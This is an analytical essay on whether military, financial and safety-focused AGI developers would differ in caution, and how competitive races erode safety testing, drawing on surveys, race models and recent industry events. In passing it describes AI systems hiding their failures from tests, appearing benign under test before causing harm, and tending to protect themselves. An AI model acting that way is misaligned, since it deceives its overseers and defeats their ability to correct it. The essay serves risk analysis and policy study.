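# Whether military, financial and safety-focused developers would differ in caution when building AGI, and what competition does to it

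## Developers, caution and competition: the terms of the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A system that could keep a company's accounts, argue its lawsuits and run its research about as well as the people who now do those jobs would qualify, but one that could only play chess would not. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and armed forces and investors take a close interest. These groups want it for different reasons, and some may be more careful than others in building it. They may also be racing one another, which could affect their caution more than their different aims do.

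The term AGI also has a looser use. In their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (a US think tank), Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) apply it to any AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and note that such a system need not be advanced.

The first AGI is the first system of the stricter kind that anyone builds and puts to use, whether or not they sell it. If one company finishes an AGI in March and uses it for internal research, and a rival starts selling one in June, the March system is the first AGI, even if the public has never heard of it.

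A serious mistake is an error in design, training, testing or release that leads to large or irreversible harm. Suppose engineers reward an AI for reports that look correct, the AI learns to hide its failures, the tests miss this, and the company then gives it control of a power grid. If the grid fails and many people die, that is a serious mistake. A chatbot giving the wrong train time is an error, but not a serious one. Deliberate misuse doesn't count either. If a general attacks a neighbouring country with an AGI that works exactly as intended, the harm is great but doesn't come from a mistake in how the AGI was built.

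### What caution is, and what it costs

Safety conservatism, or caution for short, is how much delay, cost and lost advantage a developer accepts to lower the chance of a disaster. It describes what a developer does, so a laboratory whose staff worry a great deal but release its systems on schedule anyway is not cautious in this sense.

The safety tax and competitive pressure both discourage caution. The safety tax is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure. If a company has a person approve every step an AI agent takes, and the agent gets through half as much work, the lost half is the tax. Some measures have almost no tax because they also improve the product, so adopting only those is little evidence of caution. Competitive pressure is the expected loss from letting a rival build AGI first, as the developer estimates it. A developer that wrongly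 believes a rival is close behind therefore feels the same pressure as one that is right.

A simple inequality ties these together. Let Δp be the amount by which further testing would lower the chance of a disaster, L the loss from a disaster as the developer counts it, T the safety tax and R the competitive pressure that the delay brings. A developer that weighs costs and benefits keeps testing if

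Δp × L > T + R

In a hypothetical case, three more months of testing would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The developer estimates that a disaster would cost it $500 billion, so the testing is worth $5 billion. The delay would cost $2 billion in salaries and lost sales. A rival has a 10% chance of overtaking in those months, and being second would cost $20 billion, so competitive pressure adds another $2 billion. The total cost is $4 billion, and the developer keeps testing. If the rival's chance of overtaking were 40%, and the developer's values, product and opinion of the danger stayed the same, the pressure would rise to $8 billion and the total cost to $10 billion, and the developer would release without the extra testing.

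L is where the character of a developer enters. A disaster could cost the world far more than it costs the company responsible, and a developer that counts everybody's losses will put in a much bigger number than one that counts only its own. (Real organisations seldom do this sum explicitly, and they contain people who would do it differently.)

### How to tell whether a developer is careful

Outsiders cannot see what figures a developer has in mind, so they have to judge its caution by what it does. The plainest sign is how long it spends on testing between the end of training and release. This can mislead, because a long test is a formality if its results cannot stop the release, and a developer with poor tools needs longer to learn the same thing. Another sign is the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety, though the developer's size also matters. A company that assigns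 5% of its 10,000 employees to safety has 500 people working on it, while a laboratory that assigns half of its 20 has ten. The laboratory gives up a much larger share of its resources, but the company may well learn more.

The risk that a developer accepts at release comes closest to the definition of caution. Two developers might both estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe, and one would release while the other would not. But developers usually make this estimate themselves, and they can lower it without lowering the risk.

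A developer's willingness to halt is harder to fake than talk of halting, because a halt gives up progress that competition makes valuable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview reported by Fortune that the company had discussed pauses as its models reach new levels of capability (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), but such discussions do not show that it would halt.

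The remaining sign is whether reviewers who do not depend on the developer can examine its models and internal records and publish what they find. On the day Ma's article appeared, Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, promised independent evaluators permanent access like that of employees, as part of a plan to slow the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will keep the evaluator promise on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The inequality predicts this split, because letting reviewers in does little to weaken a developer's position in the race, while slowing down alone could weaken it a great deal.

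All five are signs of caution, which is different from competence. Suppose two teams each build a system with 100 dangerous faults. The first tests for six months with methods that catch 30 of them, and the second tests for one month with methods that catch 80. The first team is more cautious by any of the measures above, but it releases a system with 70 faults, while the second team's system has 20. So a disaster does not prove that a developer was careless, and a developer that has avoided disaster may have been skilful or lucky rather than careful, or its systems may have been too weak to do much damage. This matters when comparing types of developer because the type with the best intentions may not have the best engineers or security.

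### Types of developer

A militarised project is AGI development that armed forces or security services run, pay for or direct towards their own aims. A defence ministry that trains its own model to plan operations is a clear case. A company that builds a system to an army's specification also counts, even if every engineer is a civilian.

"Financial project" can mean two kinds of developer. One is a trading firm or fund that builds AGI for its own use, to predict prices and trade on them. It has no customers and publishes nothing, because a trading advantage shrinks once others copy it. It can deploy the system by connecting it to its trading accounts, without a release that outsiders could watch for. The other is a company that sells AI to the public and is guided mainly by its investors' returns. Customers and journalists can test its products and complain about them, so it has a reputation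 to lose, but its investors expect growth. Mills (2026) observes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that high valuations put pressure on AI companies to keep producing better models. Anyone who argues that "financial" developers would be reckless needs to say which kind they mean, because the worry with a trading firm is secrecy, while the worry with an investor-driven company is haste.

A safety-focused developer is one founded with the stated purpose of making advanced AI safe, whether or not it still acts on that purpose.

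Few real developers fit only one of these descriptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes close to fitting three. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation. The directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and a company controlled by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot make the company move faster by voting, though they can sell their shares. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in all, in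 an offering that closed on 20 November.

Anthropic was also a military supplier. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on the paperwork for contracts that the US Department of Defense signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million and paid for prototypes that would, among other things, "improve military advantage". Anthropic and the department then disagreed over terms, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The company insisted on restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department wanted the software for "all lawful purposes". The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by September 2026 it had moved about 90% of its classified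 work to other suppliers. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting that month (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). Within about sixteen months, Anthropic, a safety-focused developer, had become a military contractor, lost most of that business and sold shares to the public.

OpenAI is equally mixed. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, but it also sells subscriptions and computing services, and it took one of the four Pentagon contracts. It filed confidentially for a share offering when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year. He told Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI is split into nonprofit and for-profit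 parts so that it can make decisions that do not obviously serve its shareholders. Ma also mentions more ordinary reasons for waiting, including choppy markets and the sharp fall in SpaceX's shares after its listing.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is hard to classify for a different reason. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, so it is the closest of the leading developers to an AGI project from the trading world. But it lets anyone download its models, whereas a firm protecting a trading advantage would keep them secret.

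It is therefore better to ask how much each influence affects a developer's decisions than to assign the developer to a single category. For example, a military sponsor who sets the deadline has more say over how carefully the developer tests a model than a military customer who buys the finished product.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was the first systematic attempt to count developers by type. It found 45 projects by searching conference proceedings, journals, websites and the press. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched a database of start-ups and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found 72. They recoded the 2017 data by their own rules and added projects the earlier search had missed, so there are three sets of counts.

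| | 2017, as first surveyed | 2017, with projects found later | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institution | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Military connection | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| No military connection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Military connection undetermined | 33 | 58 | 61 |
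| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Moderate on safety | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismissive of safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No position on safety found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

(The rows add up to more than the total because a few projects belong to two kinds of institution.) The increase from 45 to 72 came mostly from better searching. When the missed projects are added to the earlier count, the field grew by two projects in three years, with more projects at private companies and fewer at universities.

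Under the coding rules, a project had a military connection if it had any tie to the military, even a grant for basic research not aimed at a weapon. Most of the nine such projects in 2020 had only this kind of tie, and were typically university groups with money from a US military research agency. The exceptions were Cyc, a Texas company that had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies, and Soar, a University of Michigan project whose affiliated company advertised military applications. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign of an armed force pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that their search would not have found a secret programme.

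A project counted as "active" on safety if it had dedicated efforts on the problem, "moderate" if it acknowledged the problem without such efforts, and "dismissive" if it argued the concern was misguided. Baum had found corporate projects more likely than academic ones to be active. The 2020 figures only weakly support this. Of the purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 (45%) were active or moderate, compared with 5 of 13 (38%) purely academic ones. If one more of those 13 had been active or moderate, the gap would have closed. Many of the academic projects that ignored safety had military funding, but Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their universities set the goals, not the funders, so the pattern is weak evidence of how armies affect caution.

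These counts measure what projects published about safety, not how much delay and cost they would accept for it. The counts of motives likewise record only what projects stated. Of 45 projects at for-profit companies and similar bodies, only three stated profit as a goal.

The field has changed greatly since 2020, when a project with about 50 full-time staff counted as "large" and only four were that size: DeepMind (Google's London laboratory), OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not yet exist. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years. Military ties have spread from university grants to the leading companies. Under the old coding rule, all four companies with the 2025 contracts would count as militarily connected, and the contracts cover warfighting and intelligence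 as well as logistics. But the Pentagon relies on commercial models, so companies still control much of their design and testing.

### Three views

There are three main views about how careful these developers would be, each based on a different assumption about the inequality. The first is that military and financial projects would take less care than safety-focused developers, because they put victory or profit first and count less of the harm a disaster would do to others (a smaller L). The second is that competition matters more than the type of developer, because even a conscientious developer will cut testing short when it fears a rival is about to overtake it (a large R). The third is that self-interest keeps every developer careful, because an AGI disaster would ruin or kill those who caused it along with everyone else (an L so large that nothing outweighs it).

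## The view that military and financial projects would be less careful

The writers who come closest to this view mostly describe the pressures on such projects rather than the people running them. In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, Omohundro (2013) gave high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within milliseconds, as his main economic example of where taking humans out of decisions is most advantageous. He thought the pressure to do so was even stronger in war, where the speed of a missile-defence system can decide who lives. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2013) wrote that such systems are likely to do harm "unless they are very carefully designed".

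Shulman and Armstrong (2011) come closer to a claim about developers' character. In the outline of a paper on AI arms races, they predict that such a race would favour the powers that were most optimistic about the dangers or cared least about them. This prediction applies to competitors of any kind, so a holder of the view has to add that military and financial projects would be among the least careful.

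### Values, beliefs and ability

A person who calls a project reckless may mean that it cares less about disaster, that it believes disaster less likely, or that it is less able to prevent one. These are claims about values, beliefs and ability, and people often run them together. In the inequality Δp × L > T + R, a project that cares less has a smaller L. A project that thinks disaster unlikely will usually put a smaller figure on Δp, because it sees little risk for further testing to remove. A project with poor engineers has a smaller Δp in fact, whatever figure it believes. (Strictly, poor engineering is a lack of competence rather than of caution, but it makes the first AGI more dangerous all the same.)

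Two hypothetical projects have the same values, and each counts a disaster as a $1 trillion loss. Each could run six more months of tests, which it expects would halve the risk of disaster, at a total cost of $8 billion in safety tax and competitive pressure.

- Project A puts the risk at 4%. Testing would lower it by two percentage points, which is worth $20 billion, so A keeps testing.
- Project B puts the risk at 0.4%. Testing would lower it by 0.2 points, which is worth $2 billion, so B releases.

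A and B would make the same decision if their risk estimates were both above 1.6% or both below it. Appeals to conscience would have little effect on B. If it came to regard a disaster as twice as bad, the tests would be worth $4 billion to it and it would still release without them, but good evidence that the risk is 2% would change its decision. A third project, C, might share A's values and estimate but have tests that miss nearly every fault. If all three systems really carry a 4% risk before testing, A's tests would cut it to about 2% by release. B would release at 4%, and C at a little under 4% despite waiting as long as A.

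B need not be dishonest or callous. If ten developers estimate the same risk in good faith, those who underestimate it will tend to release first, so the first AGI is likely to come from one of them, whatever types of developer are competing. Anyone who argues that military and financial projects would be less careful therefore has to give some reason to think they would underestimate the risk more often than other developers, care less about it, or be worse at the work.

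### Reasons to worry about military projects

The most familiar reason is fear of an enemy. Shulman and Armstrong suppose that AI will at some point greatly speed up AI research. A country a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm even nuclear-armed rivals safely. A defence ministry that believes this would see six months of extra testing as time in which the country could lose everything. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, reports an extreme version from the writer James Miller, in which somebody on the losing side of a war might rationally release a dangerous AGI because a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death. A forum post, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, also predicts that hostility between countries will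 make them more willing to use AI as a weapon, and that an arms race will make them skimp on safety.

Some officials already reason this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 2024 recommendation to the US government called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

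The argument assumes that generals fear losing to a rival more than executives do, which is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of slowing "geopolitical rivals". Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, written after three years at OpenAI, tells staff at the Western AI companies that if they think the world would be better off with slower AGI development, their employer is in a race. But the same gap between rivals can put far more pressure on a ministry than on a company, because a country that comes second might lose its independence rather than sales. Defence planners are also expected to assume the worst, and may fear a threat that doesn't exist, as American planners did when they overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. Rendall and colleagues do not think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence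 (AI far more capable than people).

Secrecy mainly affects a developer's ability to be careful. Saunders points out that people who have put years into a system are poor judges of its dangers, and he wants people without a stake in the project to check the case for releasing it. He ranks the kinds of evidence that a system is safe from mathematical proof down to "vibes", and puts an argument that no independent reviewer has examined just above vibes. A classified project can bring in reviewers with security clearances, but its sponsor chooses them and decides who reads what they write.

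On the other hand, secrecy slows the spread of dangerous methods. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that publishing source code and scientific results could tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives. In a tight enough race, a developer could not win if it used any safety method that took time or reduced performance. A project that keeps its methods secret may stay further ahead and have more time for tests. But Bostrom thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, and he favours letting outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. An army could do some of this while keeping its algorithms secret. It would find it harder to be open about its goals, because its plans for using the system are what it most wants to hide. Rivals who cannot see how far the project has got may also overestimate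 its progress and rush unnecessarily.

Military rank can also keep warnings from reaching the top. A tester who finds a serious fault may have to convince an officer who has already promised his superior a delivery date, and each of them can soften the report before passing it on. Saunders recalls that atomic scientists petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him through the chain of command. Companies have bosses and deadlines too, and they can also discourage criticism. When Saunders left OpenAI, it was asking departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company, though it took steps to undo this after the story came out. Obedience can also help, because an army that decides to shut a system down can make its people comply. The clearer difference is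 the risk of going public when a warning doesn't reach the top. Saunders could resign and publish his complaints, but someone who leaves a classified programme and does the same may go to prison.

The weakest argument for this view is that armed forces would accept more risk because they are used to casualties. It assumes that people who are willing to lose soldiers for a purpose would also risk killing everyone by accident. Commanders have no use for a weapon that disobeys, and officers spend their careers planning against opponents who look for weak points. That is arguably better preparation for a deceptive AI than the software industry's habit of releasing early and repairing later. History doesn't settle the matter. Shulman and Armstrong mention that Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it was extremely improbable.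 Because the result was reassuring, it is little guide to whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon if the chance of disaster were one in a hundred. A more modest version of the argument is still reasonable, because a defence ministry answers to its own citizens and may give less weight to the deaths of foreigners. An AGI disaster could kill a great many foreigners, so the ministry's L would be too small.

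### Reasons to worry about financial projects

A trading firm can measure its profit every day but not the chance that its system will one day do something catastrophic, and staff whose pay depends on profit will focus on profit. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances towards AGI quickly, because a trading algorithm earns more if it is faster and can use more kinds of knowledge. They see little opportunity for a person to check all the algorithm's decisions.

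Traders who seek profit also have a reason to avoid losses. A faulty algorithm costs its owner money at once, and the firm can set a loss limit at which the algorithm stops. Few other developers find out about their errors so quickly. But daily losses reveal only the faults that affect daily trading. Shulman and Armstrong warn that an AI could seem benevolent while it is weak and under test, then cause great harm once it is powerful. Such a system might produce excellent results for years before it did any harm.

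Financial rewards may also arrive before the harm does. A manager might get a $5 million bonus for each year that a system runs, when the system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in any one year. If he leaves after three years, he will have earned $15 million, and there is a 94% chance that no disaster will have happened yet. This example fits a trading desk better than a company selling AI, whose investors are mostly paying for profits that are years away and that a disaster would wipe out. But those investors can sell at any time, and one who plans to sell next year has more reason to care about the next model than about a disaster ten years away.

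The strongest financial argument is that a company's owners would bear only part of the loss from a disaster. Under limited liability, they can lose only what they have put in. If a fund has $10 billion of capital and a disaster would cost the world $500 billion, somebody else bears $490 billion of the loss. Tests that cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% are worth $5 billion to the world but only $100 million to the fund's owners. If the tests cost $1 billion, the owners are better off without them. *AI arms race*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the general argument that builders have an incentive to sacrifice safety for speed if they take the benefits while the whole world bears the risk.

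Every limited company has the same protection, however, including a safety-focused one, so the argument distinguishes between types of developer only if some of them consider other people's losses anyway. Anthropic's legal form requires its directors to weigh the interests of people the company affects, while a hedge fund's normally does not. Governments could also narrow the gap by requiring AGI developers to carry insurance or hold more capital, though no insurer could pay for the largest disasters.

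A trading firm also has to hide its advantage. Bostrom notes that someone who is briefly the only person to know that a market-moving technology has become feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge. A fund with an AGI would therefore have a reason to conceal that the AGI exists, as well as how it works. A regulator could inspect the AGI in confidence without revealing it to competitors, but would have to know that it existed and have staff able to understand it. Secrecy would also make it harder for the fund to hire AI researchers, because they prefer employers who let them publish, at least in Bostrom's view in 2017.

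Hardly any of this applies to a company that sells AI to the public, and its customers may even reward care. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that if consumers favour ethical companies, the better AI firms might invest heavily in safety for selfish as well as altruistic reasons.

### Speed, recruitment and unfamiliar arguments

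Soldiers and traders both face opponents who react quickly. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a US military aim to move the operators of armed robots from "in the loop", where a person has to order an attack, to "on the loop", where the person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. In some missile defence systems, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the same shift in any field with high stakes, adversaries and little time, because once some competitors hand decisions to machines, others may have little choice but to follow.

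The claim that the builders of such systems will test them less needs a further argument. A missile interceptor does one job in predictable conditions, and Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves call such systems automatic rather than autonomous. Engineers can test a machine of that kind thoroughly and then let it act alone. An AGI would meet situations that no test had covered, and the usual remedy is to have a person approve its more important steps. How much usefulness this sacrifices depends on the task. A one-minute check makes little difference when an AGI drafts contracts, but it makes one that trades in milliseconds worthless. A sponsor that wants AGI for its speed will therefore lose far more by supervising it than other sponsors do, even if it cares just as much about avoiding disaster. Ordinary businesses also face pressure to limit supervision. Omohundro gives the example of automated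 web companies, which an owner can copy cheaply only if they need little human attention.

Recruitment could make military and financial projects less careful. Engineers who fear losing control of AGI may refuse to build weapons or work for a hedge fund. A project without them will probably estimate the risk as lower and have fewer people who know what to test for. Resignations have the same effect. Saunders writes that many or all of the people who argued, in an internal discussion at OpenAI, against releasing systems at the company's most severe risk level have left. But OpenAI is not a military or financial project, so any type of developer can lose the employees who worry about risk.

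Armed forces can also hire engineers from nuclear power and aviation, who are used to machines that kill people when they fail. It is uncertain how far that experience would carry over. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI engineers with the operators at Chernobyl. The operators neglected careful safety manuals for a well-understood device, while AI engineers have no equivalent manuals.

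Military and financial projects may also pay little attention to arguments about loss of control. The best known of these comes from Omohundro, who argues that a rational system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. A team that doesn't know this argument will release a system that passes its tests, without asking whether the system passed because it is safe or because it had a reason to appear safe.

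There is little evidence that military and financial developers are less familiar than others with the argument that AGI could be powerful enough to overcome human control. Most of the projects for which Fitzgerald and colleagues found no position on safety had no known military connection, and a secret project would not have published a position. Teaching military and financial developers the argument would not necessarily make them careful either, because a defence ministry that accepts it may decide that it must have an AGI before its enemy does.

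### Whether careful developers should lead

Some people who expect military and financial projects to be lax about safety conclude that safety-focused developers should stay ahead. With a twelve-month lead, a developer can spend six months on extra tests and still finish first. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a power with a decisive advantage from early AI might enforce safety rules on everyone and take the later steps in AI development slowly. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Holden Karnofsky's related suggestion that the first team to build an AI that only answers questions could use it to prevent others from creating AGI.

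The conclusion is most attractive to people who doubt that laws can make careless developers careful, since they would naturally hope that a careful one builds AGI first. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, describes the common objection that competition between jurisdictions will defeat regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who support regulation, add that rules may achieve little if developers privately regard them as a nuisance and the danger as overblown.

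Some invented figures show what that hope is worth. Say that an AGI from a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one from a careless developer 20%. If the careful developer has a 40% chance of finishing first, the overall risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

The careful developer pushes harder and raises its chance of finishing first to 70%, which lowers the overall risk to 13%. But to do this it raises more money and releases models sooner, and its rivals respond. If the extra hurry adds four percentage points to the risk of whichever system comes first, the total is 17%, and the careful developer has made the world less safe by trying to win.

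Before counting the effect of haste, the benefit is the increase in the careful developer's chance of winning multiplied by the difference in risk between the two developers (0.3 × 10 = 3 points). Nobody has measured that difference. Saunders believes that some Western AI companies would behave more responsibly than others, but says the size of the difference is uncertain and could change over time. If it is two points instead of ten, the benefit falls to 0.6 of a point, and a very slight increase in haste cancels it.

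The argument for leading also helps to create the haste. Saunders defines racing as doing something otherwise harmful because you think the world is better off if you win than if somebody else does. A safety-focused company that speeds up to stay ahead of careless rivals fits this definition, as does a government that speeds up to stay ahead of a dictatorship, and each can sincerely believe it is the careful one. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Miller's point that having more developers leads all of them to take more risks, because each thinks that if it doesn't take a risk, somebody else might take it first. By this reasoning, a new safety-focused company also increases risk-taking, because it adds another developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this kind of worry into a mathematical model. Rendall and colleagues apply it to countries, and advise the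 United States to work on safety, alone and with others, rather than provoke a race that everybody could lose.

Dropping out can also increase the risk. In the example, if the careful developer gives up its 40% chance and nothing else changes, the overall risk rises from 16% to 20%. Its withdrawal helps only if the remaining developers slow down enough to cut their own risk by more than four points. They might, if they had been hurrying because of that developer, but they might equally have been hurrying because of each other.

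Saunders proposes that anyone who races on these grounds should write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a big enough lead or a change in their rival that makes its victory less bad, and plan how to stop. They should also keep checking how close the rival is and seriously try to negotiate. An AI company could stop racing without closing, by switching from building more capable models to making its existing ones more reliable. A developer that wants a lead so it can work on safety loses little by publishing its conditions for stopping. If it cannot say how large a lead would be enough, outsiders cannot tell whether it wants the lead for safety or just wants to win.

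The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* rejects the whole plan, arguing that present methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend and that engineers lack the understanding to change this before superintelligence arrives. On this view, good intentions make no difference: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." In the example, both developers' risks would be close to 100%, so helping one to win would achieve almost nothing. The supplement concludes that everyone should stop. A reader who thinks that careful work could bring the risk down to 10% can reject that conclusion, but has to explain which methods would do it and why a careless rival would not use them too.

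## The view that competition matters more than the type of developer

A safety-focused developer that hurries to stay ahead of careless rivals may end up testing as little as they do. People who think competition matters more than the type of developer expect this of almost every developer. If they are right, we can better predict how safe the first AGI will be from the number of competitors and how close they are in progress than from their values.

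The inequality Δp × L > T + R shows how this could happen. Suppose further testing would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point and cost $2 billion in salaries and lost sales. A careful developer counts a disaster as a $900 billion loss, so it values the testing at $9 billion. A careless developer counts a disaster as a $300 billion loss, so it values the same testing at $3 billion.

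| Competitive pressure | Total cost of testing | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Tests | Tests |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | Tests | Releases |
| $10 billion | $12 billion | Releases | Releases |

The two developers behave differently only when the competitive pressure is between $1 billion and $7 billion. Both keep testing below that range and stop above it.

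The example treats the pressure as fixed, but each developer's haste adds to the pressure on the others. Game theorists model this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. Several such models cover AGI, or dangerous technologies in general, and their results differ on some important effects of competition.

### Why a leader can afford only so much safety

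Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race in which each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AGI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, where s is the winning team's safety level.

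A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can do one of two things:

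- It can stay behind. The leader's AGI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team.
- It can cut its own safety level to just below s − Δ and win. Its AGI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, and that is also what winning is worth to it.

The second team has no reason to overtake if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants the safest AGI that will still come first, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

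For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.6, with full enmity (e = 1). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the second team could beat it with a safety level of 0.29. The leader would then have to lower its level, the second team would respond, and so on until the leader reached 0.2. At that point the second team has given up all its precautions and still cannot get ahead. The leader wins, with an AGI that has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could stop at 0.4, because the second team would rather let it win than go below 0.2 to beat it.

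If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, two teams will be 1/3 apart on average. At full enmity the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average safety level is also 1/3 and the average chance of disaster is about 67%. With five teams, the average gap between the top two shrinks to 1/6, and the average chance of disaster rises to about 83%.

Full enmity is an extreme assumption, because few people would find a rival's safe AGI as bad as a disaster that caused human extinction. In this model, enmity (e) is how much worse a rival's safe success is than the team's own, divided by how much worse a disaster is than the team's own success. A team that fears disaster more therefore has lower enmity, even if it dislikes its rivals as much as before. With two teams, the average risk is 42% at e = 0.5. If the gap in value between a rival's safe success and a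 disaster is ten times the gap between the team's own success and the rival's, e is 1/11 and the average risk is about 9%.

The model doesn't show that developers' values are unimportant, because Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity and so left out differences between types of developer. The derivation depends on whether the second team would overtake the leader, so if enmity differed between teams, the second team's enmity would set the leader's safety level. A safety-focused leader with a hostile rival close behind would build as dangerous an AGI as a hostile leader in the same position, while a hostile leader could be much safer without being overtaken if its nearest rival was safety-focused.

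The race to the bottom follows from the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, so even the slightest cut in safety can change the winner. This adds less risk if teams differ greatly in capability, because the leader is more often too far ahead to catch. If capabilities range from 0 to 4 while complete safety still lowers a team's score by one point, the average risk for two teams at full enmity falls from 67% to 23%.

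### Whether knowing about rivals makes the race safer

One might expect developers to be calmer if they knew how far their rivals had got. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can make the race more dangerous. They compared races in which teams know every team's capability, only their own, or nobody's at all. At full enmity, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Range of capabilities | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
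|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | No capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| 0 to 1 | Their own | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 1 | Everyone's | 67% | 83% |
| 0 to 4 | No capabilities | 0% | 20% |
| 0 to 4 | Their own | 8% | 33% |
| 0 to 4 | Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if that capability is low. But the most capable team wins, so these risks can lead to disaster only if all the teams are weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, however capable they both are. This happens more often than all the teams being weak. A team that doesn't know even its own capability has, as far as it can tell, the same chance of winning as any other, so it has more reason to make sure that its AGI would be safe.

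Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins and modelled a race between two states in which luck plays a part. A number m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a small advantage counts. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30. As m approaches infinity, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

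When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities has two effects. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close cut safety to win. In a case that Emery-Xu and colleagues worked out with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge made the race more dangerous only when the race was highly decisive (m above about 6). In less decisive races, public knowledge made the race safer. When luck decides almost everything, both states choose complete safety, because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances. The warning about too much information therefore applies to races between bitter rivals in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

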